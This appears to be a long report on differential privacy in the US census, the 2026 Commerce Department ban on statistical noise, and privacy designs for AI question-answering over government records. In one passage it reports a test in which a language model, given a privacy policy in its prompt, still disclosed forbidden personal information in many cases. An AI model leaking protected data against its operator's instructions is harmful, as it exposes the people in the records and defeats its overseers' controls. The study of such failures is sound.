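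The same thing happened in the Bureau's test on the 2010 data. About 191,000 blocks had homes but no residents, and the algorithm added an average of 2.7 people to each, or roughly 525,000 in total. State totals were fixed, so it had to subtract the same number from other blocks in the same states. Among blocks with 1,000 or more residents, half lost at least 26 people.

Racially mixed areas also lost people. Empty racial categories can only gain people, and a mixed block group has fewer of them than one where nearly everyone is of the same race. In the final version, the most diverse fifth of block groups lost 2.9 people on average and the least diverse fifth gained 1.7. Both changes are small, since the average block group has about 1,400 people. The Bureau had reduced the bias in counties and tracts by fixing each area's total population before working out the details.

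Users can avoid the bias by using the counts from before the adjustment, which the Bureau calls the **noisy measurements**. Publishing them causes no privacy loss beyond what the budget already allows, because the adjusted tables are post-processed versions of them. The Bureau refused at first. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 the Bureau released the noisy measurements from a test on 2010 data, but that it had deleted those from an earlier test. The Bureau released the noisy measurements for the 2020 redistricting data in June 2023, according to *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024).

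Kenny and McCartan's team found the files too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial populations. A block's population might appear as −40, for example, so the files are most useful to researchers who can model the noise.

### Voting districts

States build voting districts from precincts, which typically have one or two thousand residents. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the published 2010 data with two versions that the Bureau had run through TopDown in April 2021, at ε = 12.2 and ε = 4.5. The less noisy version (ε = 12.2) changed the average precinct's population by 18 people, or about 1%.

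Mixed precincts tended to lose people to homogeneous ones, and moderately Democratic precincts also lost people on average. These shifts were around 5 to 15 people per precinct. The model used to find them explained only 9 to 12% of the variation in the errors, so most of the error in any one precinct was random. When a state combines hundreds of precincts into a district, random errors largely cancel, but a bias can add up if similar precincts are close together. The average congressional district in the study changed by 308 people, and two districts in and around Philadelphia changed by an average of 2,151.

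The team then used software to draw 10,000 sets of congressional districts for Pennsylvania from the less noisy version. In every set, each district's population was within 0.1% of the average, or about 700 people. When the team measured the same districts with the original 2010 data, 9,915 of the sets broke that limit. Smaller districts did worse. For the Louisiana State Senate, every set broke even a 1% limit in some tests.

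These failure rates overstate the problem, because a set of 18 districts fails if just one of them is over the limit, and the original data were never accurate to 0.1% either. The Supreme Court's standard of nearly equal districts applies to the official count, even if that count contains errors. A state that balances its districts on the published 2020 data therefore meets the standard, although the noise makes the districts' actual populations slightly less equal.

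The effects on race and party are harder to dismiss. When the team simulated districts for the South Carolina State House using the noisy data, evidence that the real map had split up Black voters disappeared or reversed. When the team used the noisy data to reanalyze a voting-rights case over a New York school board, it identified fewer minority voters and fewer districts where they formed a majority. Courts often have to decide about one such district, and a small average error across the state doesn't show that the data are accurate there.

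*Census TopDown* (2022), by Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues, was more reassuring. They tested TopDown and a simpler version called ToyDown, mainly on reconstructed 2010 data from Texas. They found that mapmakers could still balance populations tolerably well. Analysts could also still detect racially polarised voting if they gave larger precincts more weight, since noise can swamp the data from a precinct with few voters. Kenny and colleagues called the study a valuable contribution but noted that it concentrated on one county and used an older version of the algorithm.

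The 2021 findings are based on settings that the Bureau never used for the real data. The Bureau revised the algorithm after comments from Kenny's team and others, and the larger privacy-loss budget alone would cut the noise by about a third if it were divided in the same proportions. In the Bureau's own tests of the final version, the data met its accuracy target for racial data in congressional and state legislative districts and in all 73 voting-rights examples that the Justice Department supplied. Districts near the 50% threshold for a minority majority changed by only a handful of people, but that is enough to move a district across that threshold, about equally often in either direction.

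### Was the old method more accurate?

A fair comparison needs the original responses as its baseline, because swapping had already introduced errors into the published 2010 data. Outsiders can't see those responses, but the noisy measurements equal the true counts plus noise that averages zero. Kenny and McCartan's team subtracted the noisy measurements from the published figures for thousands of areas and averaged the differences. This cancelled the true counts and averaged out the noise, leaving the average bias of the published figures. They did this for both the swapped 2010 tables and TopDown's version of the same census.

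Both methods were nearly unbiased on average for total populations and racial groups, and their errors were similar in size. The errors were larger for Hispanic and multiracial people, and could be large relative to the population in small places. Biases in different areas can cancel out when averaged over thousands of areas, so this result does not contradict the earlier finding about mixed precincts.

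The two methods are similar mainly in their racial figures. Swapping left each block's total population and number of adults exactly as the census had recorded them, but TopDown changed both. TopDown was therefore less accurate for drawing districts of equal population.

Counting mistakes caused much larger errors than the added noise in most areas. Abowd and colleagues compare TopDown's errors with two Bureau simulations of the 2010 Census. One repeats the census with the same rate of mistakes to measure how much the counts vary, and the other estimates the effect of missing some people and counting others twice.

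| Source of error | Average error for a block | Average error for a county |
|---|---|---|
| TopDown | 4.8 | 1.75 |
| Repeating the census | 1.5 | 117 |
| Missed and double-counted people | 5.4 | 964 |

TopDown's noise does not grow with an area's population as counting errors do, so in a county it is negligible by comparison. In a block, the noise is about as large as the error from missed and double-counted people. Because the squares of independent errors add, the noise raises the combined error in a block from 5.4 people to about 7.

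The 2020 undercounts were much larger than the noise in most areas. The Bureau's follow-up survey estimated that the census had missed about 5% of Hispanic residents and 3.3% of Black residents, while overcounting non-Hispanic white residents by about 1.6%. In a tract with 2,000 Hispanic residents, a 5% undercount would leave out 100 people. In the Bureau's test, TopDown changed a tract's Hispanic count by about four people on average.

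Research on school funding reached a similar conclusion. In 2022 Ryan Steed and colleagues simulated differentially private noise in the poverty estimates that the government uses to divide money for disadvantaged pupils. They found that ordinary errors in those estimates misdirected far more money than the noise did. Because they tested a possible mechanism rather than TopDown itself, their result compares the size of the two problems but does not show how accurate the 2020 figures were.

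### The lawsuits

Alabama sued the Department of Commerce, which runs the Census Bureau, in March 2021, arguing that the noise would give the state false figures for drawing its districts. That June, three federal judges declined to stop the Bureau, ruling that Alabama could not yet show harm because the Bureau had not published the data.

America First Legal, a law firm co-founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, filed another challenge in September 2025 on behalf of Florida Republicans. The Center Square reports that the suit objected to differential privacy and to imputation, in which the Bureau estimates how many people it missed in places such as nursing homes and student halls. The suit alleged that Florida lost two House seats because of these methods.

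The noise cannot have cost any state a seat, because none was added to state totals. Cory McCartan, who worked on both studies led by Kenny, made this point to The Center Square. As an expert for the suit's opponents, he also calculated that removing the 16,500 people added in Florida by imputation would not have changed any state's number of seats. Florida had better grounds to complain about the count itself, since the follow-up survey estimated that the census had missed about 3.5% of its residents.

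The court dismissed the suit in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had waited too long. They filed a new version that dropped differential privacy and challenged only imputation, and the court dismissed that on 7 July. The Supreme Court docketed their appeal on 18 August. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asks the justices to uphold the dismissal. The two questions it presents are whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge imputation and whether they sued in time. In mid-October, Pedroso (2026) reported in *ICYMI*, a statement from a foundation that backs the suit's opponents, that the Court had yet to decide. Neither lawsuit has produced a ruling on whether the noise was lawful.

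### Lessons for a question-answering system

The Census Bureau took months to divide its privacy budget among the tables it would publish, even though it knew which tables those were before it added any noise. A grounded model's operators would have to divide their budget before they knew what questions people would ask. They could reserve shares for particular uses, but someone would need the authority to decide whether, for example, a health question matters more than a tax question.

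According to the U.S. Census Bureau, a committee of its career executives decides how to balance accuracy, confidentiality and the amount of data released. The Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes how a working group compared ten methods and again chose formally private noise for census block population counts, but did not yet decide how accurate those counts should be. A 2026 order against noise has since superseded the plan.

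TopDown also handled people and homes as separate files to avoid the extra noise that joins require. Abowd and colleagues warn that dividing a sparsely populated area's residents by its occupied homes gives an unreliable household size. A block with eight people in three homes might appear to have 13 people in one home. This problem would arise constantly in a merged national database, which is worth building because it can join tax, health and benefit records.

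Added noise would reduce accuracy most for small groups, as it did in the census. Operators could improve the answers for some small groups by planning counts for them, as the Census Bureau did for tribal areas, but each planned group would leave less of the privacy budget for the others. Users who asked about an unplanned group would get less accurate answers, as people do when they use census data for ordinary block groups.

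The designers of a live system would also have to decide whether to adjust its noisy answers. Without adjustment, the counts of men and women might not add up to the total, and some answers would be negative. Adjustment would fix this but inflate the counts for small and empty groups, as it did in the census. It would also make the size of the error harder to state. The Bureau published the algorithm's code and settings, but the errors in the adjusted figures depend on the confidential data and follow no simple formula. For an unadjusted count with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, the system could report that the true figure is 95% likely to be within about 20 of the answer.

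Error margins may help with trust, which the Bureau struggled to keep. Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction". For almost two years after the redistricting data came out, users had no noisy measurements to test such claims against. But the Bureau's openness about the noise also attracted criticism. Swapping, whose rules were secret, had altered racial counts by a similar amount in earlier censuses and drew far less protest.

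## Why did the United States ban noise in census statistics in 2026?

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned noise from the Census Bureau's statistics. The ban covers both the differential privacy used for the 2020 Census and the record swapping used before it. Officials say it will make published figures more accurate and easier to trust. Opponents expect the public to lose either privacy or local data, and some suspect that the government wants a reason to stop asking about race.

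### What the order requires

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026) applies to all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) release. BEA produces the national economic accounts, including GDP. The order defines and ranks three kinds of disclosure avoidance.

| Method | Definition in the order | Status |
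|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Reducing the detail of published statistics, such as by rounding, grouping or using ranges | Preferred for all products |
| Suppression | "Expressly redacting certain values" | Last resort, if the law prohibits coarsening or it would "substantially defeat" a product's accuracy or usability |
| Noise infusion | Modifying a dataset by "adding random values, or noise, to certain entries" | Banned |

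The order took effect immediately. It makes accurate and objective information a "primary objective", and requires each agency's director and the Department's lawyers to check the laws that apply to each product before release. It does not override any statute, so the Bureau must still keep census responses confidential under Title 13. To comply with both the order and Title 13 without adding noise, the Bureau must publish less detail wherever a full table would expose someone.

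The order has two exceptions. The agencies may share data with each other and with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and they may use noise in work that another body pays for if the work uses no data protected by the agencies' confidentiality laws. The Census Bureau has since said that the order does not affect statistics it has already published. Staff and outside researchers can still use noise in papers that carry a disclaimer saying the views are their own.

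The order names no specific techniques, so the Bureau had to decide which ones count as noise. Nick Hart, who heads the non-profit Data Foundation, describes the result in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026), a report on an August meeting with the Bureau's leaders. Hart reports that the ban covers swapping, and also synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) when it is a product's final protection. The Bureau may still use synthetic data to fill in missing answers or to test software.

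The Bureau may also use random rounding in some products. This might turn a count of 7 into 5 with 60% probability and into 10 with 40% probability, so that the result is right on average. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the Bureau permits such methods because they leave the underlying records intact. This is a weak distinction, since the 2020 noise did not alter the stored responses either. Random rounding would also offer little protection in a live system that rounded afresh each time, because users could repeat a query and average the answers to estimate the true count. The Bureau has ruled out random rounding for the 2030 Census, and an internal committee must approve it separately for any other product.

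### The case for the ban

Quinterno notes that the order does not explain why noise is unacceptable. The fullest public explanation came on 2 August, when the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, and a deputy director, Michael Lachanski, took questions at a statistics conference in Boston. Cook said the order meant that the Bureau would "collect data and disseminate more or less what it's collected". The two officials argued that noise undermines trust because it changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. They also said the White House budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about it.

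Supporters of the ban can point out that readers can see where an office has coarsened or suppressed a figure, but can't tell which figures noise has changed. The Center for Renewing America made a similar complaint when it charged "statistical fiction."

The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), which takes no position on whether the order should stand, describes a coarsened figure as "true, just less detailed". This is right for ranges and merged areas, but a rounded figure usually differs from the actual count. Rounding to the nearest ten produces an average error of about 2.5, which is larger than the 2020 method's average error for county populations but smaller than its average error for block populations. An advantage of rounding is that readers know the error can't exceed five.

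The accuracy argument is stronger for blocks than for counties, because counting errors in counties were much larger than the noise. Jarosz and colleagues, who oppose the order, report that the officials in Boston offered anecdotes but no strong research for their case.

### The case against it

A week after the order, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argued in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing a method does not remove the trade-off between privacy and useful data. The Data Foundation agrees and expects useful data to be lost in other ways, through larger areas, fewer published cells or withheld tables.

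The Association of Public Data Users (APDU) predicts that the ban will lead to less privacy, less usable data or both. Rural areas are most at risk. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) notes that 33 Kansas counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants and warns that even county figures may be hard to publish there. Schools that plan by single year of age might get only five- or ten-year age groups. Researchers could apply to use the full records in secure facilities, but a small county may have neither a facility nearby nor staff to send.

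Cynthia Dwork, who helped to invent differential privacy, and her co-signers reject coarsening altogether. A statistics office could in principle make coarsening safe by checking all its tables together, but that is difficult for a census with billions of statistics. Cook said in Boston that the Bureau still interprets Title 13 as forbidding any release that would let outsiders reconstruct and identify people's records. If the Bureau enforces that strictly, it will publish less data rather than expose those records. However, Hart lists how to measure the disclosure risk as an open question, and officials acknowledged that AI tools make it harder to estimate.

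Some people who disliked the 2020 method also oppose the ban. According to APDU, they have "deep concerns" about losing access to information on their communities. The two objections are consistent because the order does not restore the swapping the Bureau used in 2010. The last redistricting data published without noise, from 1980, had less detail on race, no counts of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas.

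Opponents also object to how the Department made the decision. It did not ask for public comment, and it overruled the Bureau's own working group on the 2030 Census. *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, says the Center's staff know of no precedent for an order that overrides statistical agencies' technical expertise.

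Jarosz and colleagues make the most serious allegation, that leaked plans for the 2030 Census use the order as a "pretext" for dropping race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the questionnaire. Removing a question does prevent the census from disclosing the answers, and the Bureau's own attack revealed race and ethnicity. But removing those two questions would also deprive courts of the figures they use to judge whether a voting map splits up minority voters. The leaked plans show that officials connected the two policies, but not that the Department issued the order so that the questions could be dropped.

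### A policy choice or a technical one?

The Department presents the ban as a policy choice that it can make internally. The Data Foundation offers a way to test this claim by arguing that accountable officials should decide how much disclosure risk is acceptable and how much accuracy to give up for protection, while statisticians should choose the method that meets those targets with the least loss of useful data.

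The Bureau's earlier practice also fell short of this standard. Hart argues that its staff presented the choice of ε, the limit on privacy loss, as a technical matter when it was a decision about acceptable risk. The American Statistical Association has called the size of the privacy budget "both a policy and social question". Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the Boston session, agreed that finding the right balance is "inherently a policy decision".

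The Data Foundation interprets the order as a policy judgement about how much officials may alter published values, though it admits that the boundary is unclear. At least three speakers in Boston disagreed, saying that officials may put accuracy first but that experts should choose the method.

The speakers have the better argument. The order bans one family of methods for every product, even where noise would produce smaller errors than rounding at the same level of risk, and it sets no target for accuracy and no limit on risk. It also ranks rounding, which alters figures, above suppression, which withholds them, so officials can't defend the ban as a value judgement that a missing figure is always better than an altered one.

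### What has changed so far

The first visible effect was on the American Community Survey (ACS), a yearly survey of income, education, housing and health insurance. On 4 August the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year estimates, which cover places with at least 65,000 residents. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order for the delay in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 4 September and asked the Department to resolve the problem.

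The Bureau published the estimates on 29 October, about seven weeks later than the year before. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables with small cells against the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau had published less. This is mildly reassuring, but large places are the easiest to protect.

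The five-year estimates will be a harder test because they cover places of every size. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was working towards releasing them in January 2027. They normally come out in December, but the order may not have caused the delay, since slides from the Texas Demographic Center show that the previous set also came out late, on 29 January 2026. The new set will combine four years of data with noise and one year without it. The first set with no noise will cover 2025 to 2029.

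The table gives the position for other products, as the Bureau and Jarosz and colleagues described it in August.

| Product | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| County Business Patterns, on firms and jobs in each county | Must stop using noise; the Bureau is considering alternatives, including restricted access |
| Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics, on jobs and earnings | Still uses noise, because data-sharing agreements with about 12 states require it |
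| Main economic indicators | Little change, since most already use suppression |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Returns to suppression |
| Poverty estimates for small areas | No change planned |
| 2030 Census | Research plans disrupted; demonstration data due in mid-2027 |

County Business Patterns may lose the most detail. If the Census Bureau returns to suppression, the closest comparison is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' census of jobs and wages, which withholds about 60% of its figures. BEA has also begun to comply, starting with its 10 June release on foreign investment.

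The demonstration data for 2030 will include a simulated version of the unprotected census file. This will let outside researchers measure the errors and the disclosure risk directly, which they could not do with the confidential 2010 and 2020 responses. Hart reports that the Bureau will use the researchers' feedback to make decisions in 2028.

The census questions may change too. In October, Hardy (2026) reported in *Counted* that the White House budget office was reviewing proposals to classify noncitizens as nonresidents, add a citizenship question, and roll back the standards for collecting data on race and ethnicity. The public had until 13 October to comment.

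### What the ban means for AI systems

The order covers statistics from two agencies. It does not apply to the tax, benefit or immigration records that other agencies use in their daily work, so it does not stop those agencies from connecting a language model to the records. It also leaves other agencies free to use differential privacy, although APDU fears that they will be slower to adopt it because the Census Bureau has usually led the way.

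The ban could therefore widen the gap between what officials can find out and what the public can. A public chatbot that relies on official tables can't give a village's poverty rate if the Bureau publishes only the county's. An official with access to a merged database could still get the exact figure, along with the names of the people it counts.

Missing figures can also lead to wrong answers. Suppose the Bureau publishes counts for seven of a county's ten villages and withholds the other three. If a text-to-SQL model writes a query to add up all ten, standard SQL skips the blanks and returns the total for the seven. Unless the developers have planned for this, the model may report that total as the county's, without warning the user that it is too low.

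A Census Bureau chatbot would probably fall under the order if it calculated new figures for the public from confidential responses. This is an interpretation, because the order does not mention chatbots or define "statistical product". A federal policy directive that Jarosz and colleagues quote uses the term for information "made available for public use" that describes groups, which would include a chatbot's answer about disability rates in a town. Lachanski's rule of thumb, that the order affects any number in a report that Title 13 would protect, also suggests that the order would cover the chatbot. The Bureau applies the order to experimental products as well, so calling the chatbot experimental would not exempt it.

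On this reading, such a chatbot could not use differential privacy or the cell-key method. It would have to rely on coarsening and suppression, which users can often defeat with follow-up questions. A chatbot that only quoted published tables would not need noise, and one restricted to the Bureau's staff would probably fall outside the order because its answers would not be for public use. The exception for paid work might also let the Bureau build another agency a system that adds noise to its answers, using only that agency's records.

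The legal review would be harder to apply to a chatbot. The order requires the Bureau's director and the Department's lawyers to evaluate each product before release, and the Data Foundation notes that they have not settled whether one review can cover later releases. They could review the chatbot once before launch if the whole system counts as one product. But if each answer is a separate product, they would have to review every answer before the user saw it, which would make a live public chatbot impossible.

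## Where must the protection sit in a question-answering system?

A government can protect a merged database at several points between the stored records and the user's screen. It can instruct the model not to reveal personal information, control what passes between the model and the data, give the model only data that a statistics office has already protected, or admit only approved analysts and check what they take away. These designs differ in how they handle a user who asks how many people in a town receive disability benefit and also owe tax. Suppose the town has 20,000 residents, of whom 1,600 receive the benefit, 1,200 owe tax and 140 do both.

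| Design | What the model sees | What the user gets | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discreet model | Whole records | 140, or a guess | Anything in the records |
| Gate | The question and the schema | A noisy count, such as 131 | A limited amount, until the budget runs out |
| Protected copy | Published tables or artificial records | The copy's figure, or none | No more than the copy itself reveals |
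| Closed environment | Records without names, if analysts use a model | A table that staff have checked | Whatever analysts recognise or checkers miss |

### Telling the model to be discreet

In the simplest design, the operator gives an agent access to every record and tells it to report statistics but never reveal anything about an individual. The agent runs a query or opens the files, then reports an exact count, such as 140. This design would be unsafe even if the agent obeyed perfectly, because users could subtract one exact count from another to learn about one person.

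Models do not always follow privacy instructions. *PIMENTO*, a September 2026 paper from the University of Michigan, includes a test in which GPT-5.6-Luna answered questions from text about patients, consumers and students. The prompt contained a privacy policy based on a US law, but the model revealed forbidden information in 18% of the health cases, 44% of the children's cases and 52% of the consumer cases. When another model first removed whatever it classified as forbidden, the rates fell to 7%, 7% and 39%.

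*Agents That Know Too Much* argues that privacy controls must cover an agent's whole run, not only its final answer. The whole run would include the agent's logs.

### A gate between the model and the data

With a gate, the model receives only the question and the schema, and writes a query. The gate is separate software that runs the query, adds noise to the result and deducts the query's privacy loss from the privacy budget. If the true answer is 140 and the noise has a typical size of 10, the user might see 131. The model never receives the true answer, so it can't repeat it. If a user tricks the model into writing a strange query, the gate returns a noisy answer to that query or rejects it.

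The model's choice of query still affects how much noise the answer needs. Suppose the database stores each resident's town both in the resident's own row and in a table of addresses. A query can count a town's residents either way, and both versions return 140. If the query uses the residents' own rows, deleting any one row changes the count by at most 1. But if it uses the address table, and 40 of the 140 live in one care home, deleting the care home's row changes the count by 40. A gate that protects every row would then have to add about 40 times as much noise.

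The system in *PIMENTO* looks for the version that needs the least noise. The best version depends on the data, so comparing versions on the real records would reveal something about them. The system therefore makes an artificial copy of the database once, with a privacy loss of ε = 1.6, and compares the versions on that copy.

The search works in four steps.

1. The model writes several complete queries. The software breaks them into steps, such as adding a table, and tries other continuations.
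2. It runs each finished query on the artificial copy and groups the queries that give the same answer. It treats the largest group as the one most likely to be correct.
3. It estimates how much noise each query needs and how much each table contributes to that. It then steers the search away from tables that add a lot of noise.
4. It takes the query that needs the least noise from the largest group, runs it on the real data and adds noise with ε = 1.

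On 886 test questions, the system found a correct query with the least possible noise 75.3% of the time, compared with 49.1% when the same model wrote only one query. Its noise was 4.1 to 9.6 times lower than when models wrote one query, whether or not they were asked to keep noise low. The search does not reduce the ε that each answer uses, so ten questions would use a total ε of 11.6.

The chosen query was wrong in about 18% of the tests. A wrong query might, for example, count everyone who has ever owed tax. Such errors do not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the gate sets the noise for whichever query it runs, but the user gets a wrong number with no warning.

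The guarantee covers only counts, so it can't protect an answer about the average tax debt. It also protects one row at a time, so in a merged database, a resident with rows in the benefit, tax and health tables gets weaker protection than the stated ε implies.

### Turning an access policy into database rules

Some users have a right to exact answers about some people. A policy might let a benefits officer see the tax debts of claimants on the officer's own caseload, to arrange repayments. *PIMENTO* uses a language model to translate such policies into database views, which are saved queries that users can read like tables. The approach follows contextual integrity, a theory in which the right to share information depends on who shares it with whom, about whom, for what purpose and under what conditions.

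This policy would need one view that identifies benefits officers, another that finds the tax debts, and a third that links each officer to the right claimants. When an officer asks a question, the database fills in the officer's identity and stated purpose and returns only the rows that meet every condition. The language model has no part in deciding which rows to return. An officer with 30 clients could get an exact count of those who owe tax and a noisy count for the rest of the town.

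The team scored the translations with F1, which combines the share of the model's mappings that were right with the share of the right mappings that it found. The paper's headline figure of up to 89% is for a children's privacy law. The score was 71% for a consumer privacy law and 68% for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

The proof that the views enforce the policy assumes that the translation is correct. If the model omits a permission, the officer gets too little data, which is inconvenient but safe. But omitting the words "on the officer's own caseload" would make the database consistently enforce a rule that lets every benefits officer see the tax debts of every claimant in the country. The system checks that each clause has produced a view and that the rules allow at least some access, but a misread clause can pass both checks.

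With the model's own translations, 0% of answers about health, 1.3% of those about children and 2.1% of those about consumers leaked forbidden information, but none did when the views were correct. Leaks were probably rare because the system releases exact data only when a rule permits it, so many translation errors would only have withheld data. But each test had only 150 cases, and zero leaks in 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

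A wrong permission can also weaken the protection that noise provides. One version of the system treats as public any record the user is already allowed to see, and adds only enough noise to protect the rest. When users could see 90% of the records, this cut the noise by 11% to 56%. If the translation wrongly lists a claimant's record as permitted, the system no longer accounts for that claimant when it sets the amount of noise.

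People can check the views before the system goes live, which they can't do with a model's decisions about future questions. The three laws needed between 68 and 103 mappings each, few enough for a lawyer and a database specialist to read. A merged database would fall under many more laws, and reviewers would have to check the views again whenever a law or table changed.

### Hiding the question from an outside model

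A gate protects the records, but a company that hosts the language model still receives the question and the schema. A question about a named resident may itself be sensitive. *MaskSQL* (Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to hide this information. A small model on the government's computers finds the sensitive words and replaces them with symbols. The outside model might receive "How many T1 in V1 receive C3 and owe C7?" and write a query with the same symbols. Local software then puts the real words back and runs the query.

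On 300 difficult questions, the method produced a correct query 55.7% of the time, compared with 75.7% for GPT-4.1 with nothing hidden and 50.7% for the best method that used only small local models. The small model replaced only 61% of the sensitive words with symbols, and GPT-4.1 could guess about a quarter of the replaced words. In the example, "owe" suggests that C7 is some kind of debt. Slightly less than half of the sensitive words therefore stayed hidden.

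Masking also doesn't protect the answer, so the system would still need a gate. A government could avoid the problem by running a larger model itself. In *PIMENTO*'s tests, a downloadable model with 32 billion parameters wrote correct queries 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna.

### Adding noise to answers from text

An official might also ask why people on disability benefit in this town fall behind with their tax. The answer may be in caseworkers' notes. In private retrieval, software finds the relevant notes and divides them into groups. The model generates a candidate for the next word of the answer from each group separately. Each candidate counts as a vote, and the software adds noise to the vote counts before choosing the word. Each note can change only one vote per word, so it has a limited effect on the answer.

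The results are usable mainly at weak privacy settings. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) tested one such method on company emails, using perplexity, a measure of text quality on which lower is better. Perplexity was 42 at ε = 1 and 3.0 at ε = 10, compared with 3.3 for a model that had no access to the emails. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) did better by releasing only common keywords from several draft answers and writing the final answer from those. Its method beat a model without documents from about ε = 2 per answer. By simple addition, a hundred answers would use a total ε of 200.

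Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, answered 100 questions with a total ε of 10 and usually did better than a model without documents. With a single budget shared by all questions, similar quality would have required an ε above 1,000. Their method gives each document its own budget and deducts from it only when the document is relevant to a question. In the main tests each document had enough budget for one question, after which the system stopped using it. A second official who asked about tax arrears would therefore get a worse answer than the first, although the system could reuse the earlier answer without spending more of the budget.

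*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) calculates how fast documents would disappear. A document needed by one question in a hundred has an even chance of surviving about 70 questions, while one needed by one question in four has less than an even chance of surviving three. After a factory closure, when everyone asks about the same few hundred families, the most useful documents would disappear first.

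Zhang also points out that these systems protect documents, not people. At ε = 10 per document, the guarantee for a patient with 20 records weakens to ε = 200. Showing users the source documents, as many chatbots do, breaks the guarantee completely. Three of the five systems in the survey work mainly at ε = 10, and Zhang found no justification for that value except that the methods start to be useful there.

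In two tests at ε = 10, attackers did no better than chance at telling whether a document was in the collection. This is encouraging evidence about those attacks, but the guarantee at ε = 10 does not rule out an almost perfect attack.

### A copy protected in advance

A statistics office can instead use the whole privacy budget once, to produce a set of protected tables or artificial records, and give the model only those. The model can then answer any number of questions, because reusing the protected data uses no more of the budget. Even if a user got the model to print everything it had, the user would see only the protected data.

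If the office has published a table of benefit claims by tax debt for each town, the model can look up the answer. If it has published the two subjects separately, the tables show that 8% of residents receive the benefit and 6% owe tax, but not how many are in both groups. The model might multiply the two shares and report 96 people instead of 140. Artificial records can produce the same error if the software that made them did not preserve the link between benefit and debt.

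Artificial text is harder to make than artificial tables. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) describes a method that groups records by keyword and has a language model rewrite each group as a new document, adding random noise to the choice of each word. The team tested it on medical records about 100 invented diseases, which no model could know from training. Three models named the right disease 61–67% of the time with the artificial records at ε = 10, and 85–87% of the time with the originals. Two older methods of making artificial text scored zero because they lost the names of the diseases.

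The artificial records also protected patients' names. In 100 attacks on the original records, the models revealed full names 81 to 90 times. With the artificial records, they did so about once or less on average.

For diseases with at most 30 records, the method was right less than 1% of the time, compared with 79% for those with more than 150. The team calls this inherent in private retrieval, since a reliable answer about a rare disease would reveal that such patients exist. That is true of a disease with one patient, but a simple noisy count at ε = 1 would be off by only 1 on average, so it would easily show the presence of a disease with 30. Much of the loss therefore comes from generating text, and an office could publish a table of diseases alongside the artificial records.

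The team also compared its fixed copy with a method that adds noise to each live answer. The two were about equally accurate for one question. When a total ε of 20 was split across 20 questions, the live method failed completely, while the fixed copy stayed as accurate as before.

### A closed environment with checks at the exit

Register researchers in the Netherlands, like those in Denmark, work with detailed records on computers that the statistics office controls. Researchers in the United States can apply to use confidential census records in secure Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. An approved analyst could join the benefit and tax records there, count the 140 people, and ask to take the number out. Staff would check the number for small groups and other risks before releasing it.

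Such environments replaced looser arrangements because of security concerns. For example, the Department for Education used to send researchers physical copies of England's pupil data until the privacy regulator raised such concerns, according to the *Interim evaluation of ADR UK* (2024).

The Secure Research Service of Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) supports more than 800 projects and can serve over 5,000 accredited researchers. Two people independently check every output by hand, according to *SOAR*, a DARE UK page about a trial of software to help the checkers. Smith, Albashir and colleagues, in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, call manual checking a major bottleneck.

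The software flags possible disclosures but does not replace the checkers. DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer* reports that the ONS got the Python version working in its environment but had compatibility problems with the versions for the statistical packages Stata and R. UK Data Service's *SOCRATES* describes a similar trial that was due to end in October 2026. Neither project's summary gives an error rate, so there is little public evidence on how many disclosures the software would miss.

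Even with such help, human checkers could not keep up with a public chatbot. If two people spent five minutes each on every answer, 200,000 requests a day would take more than 4,000 full-time checkers.

Analysts could use a language model inside the closed environment, as long as it ran on the environment's own computers. Checkers could review the model's tables much as they would any others. A paragraph based on case notes would be harder to check, because an odd detail might identify someone the checker has never heard of. A model trained on the records should not leave the environment without special tests. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) explains that a trained model is too complex for a person to check by reading, and reports that such environments lacked mature procedures for releasing one.

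Of the four designs, only the closed environment routinely shows individual records to the person asking, so an analyst may recognise a neighbour without taking any data out of it. The protection depends on choosing analysts carefully, removing names and punishing misuse.

### A fixed release or live answers?

A protected copy and a gate are good at different questions.

| Question | Fixed release | Live answers |
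|---|---|---|
| How many people claim the benefit in each town? | Yes, any number of times | Yes, but each new answer uses budget |
| How many claimants also owe tax, if nobody planned that table? | Only if the copy preserves the link | Yes, while the budget lasts |
| Did the number rise this week? | Only if the office updates the release every week | Yes, but noise may hide a small change |
| Do any of three named neighbours owe tax? | No | No useful answer |

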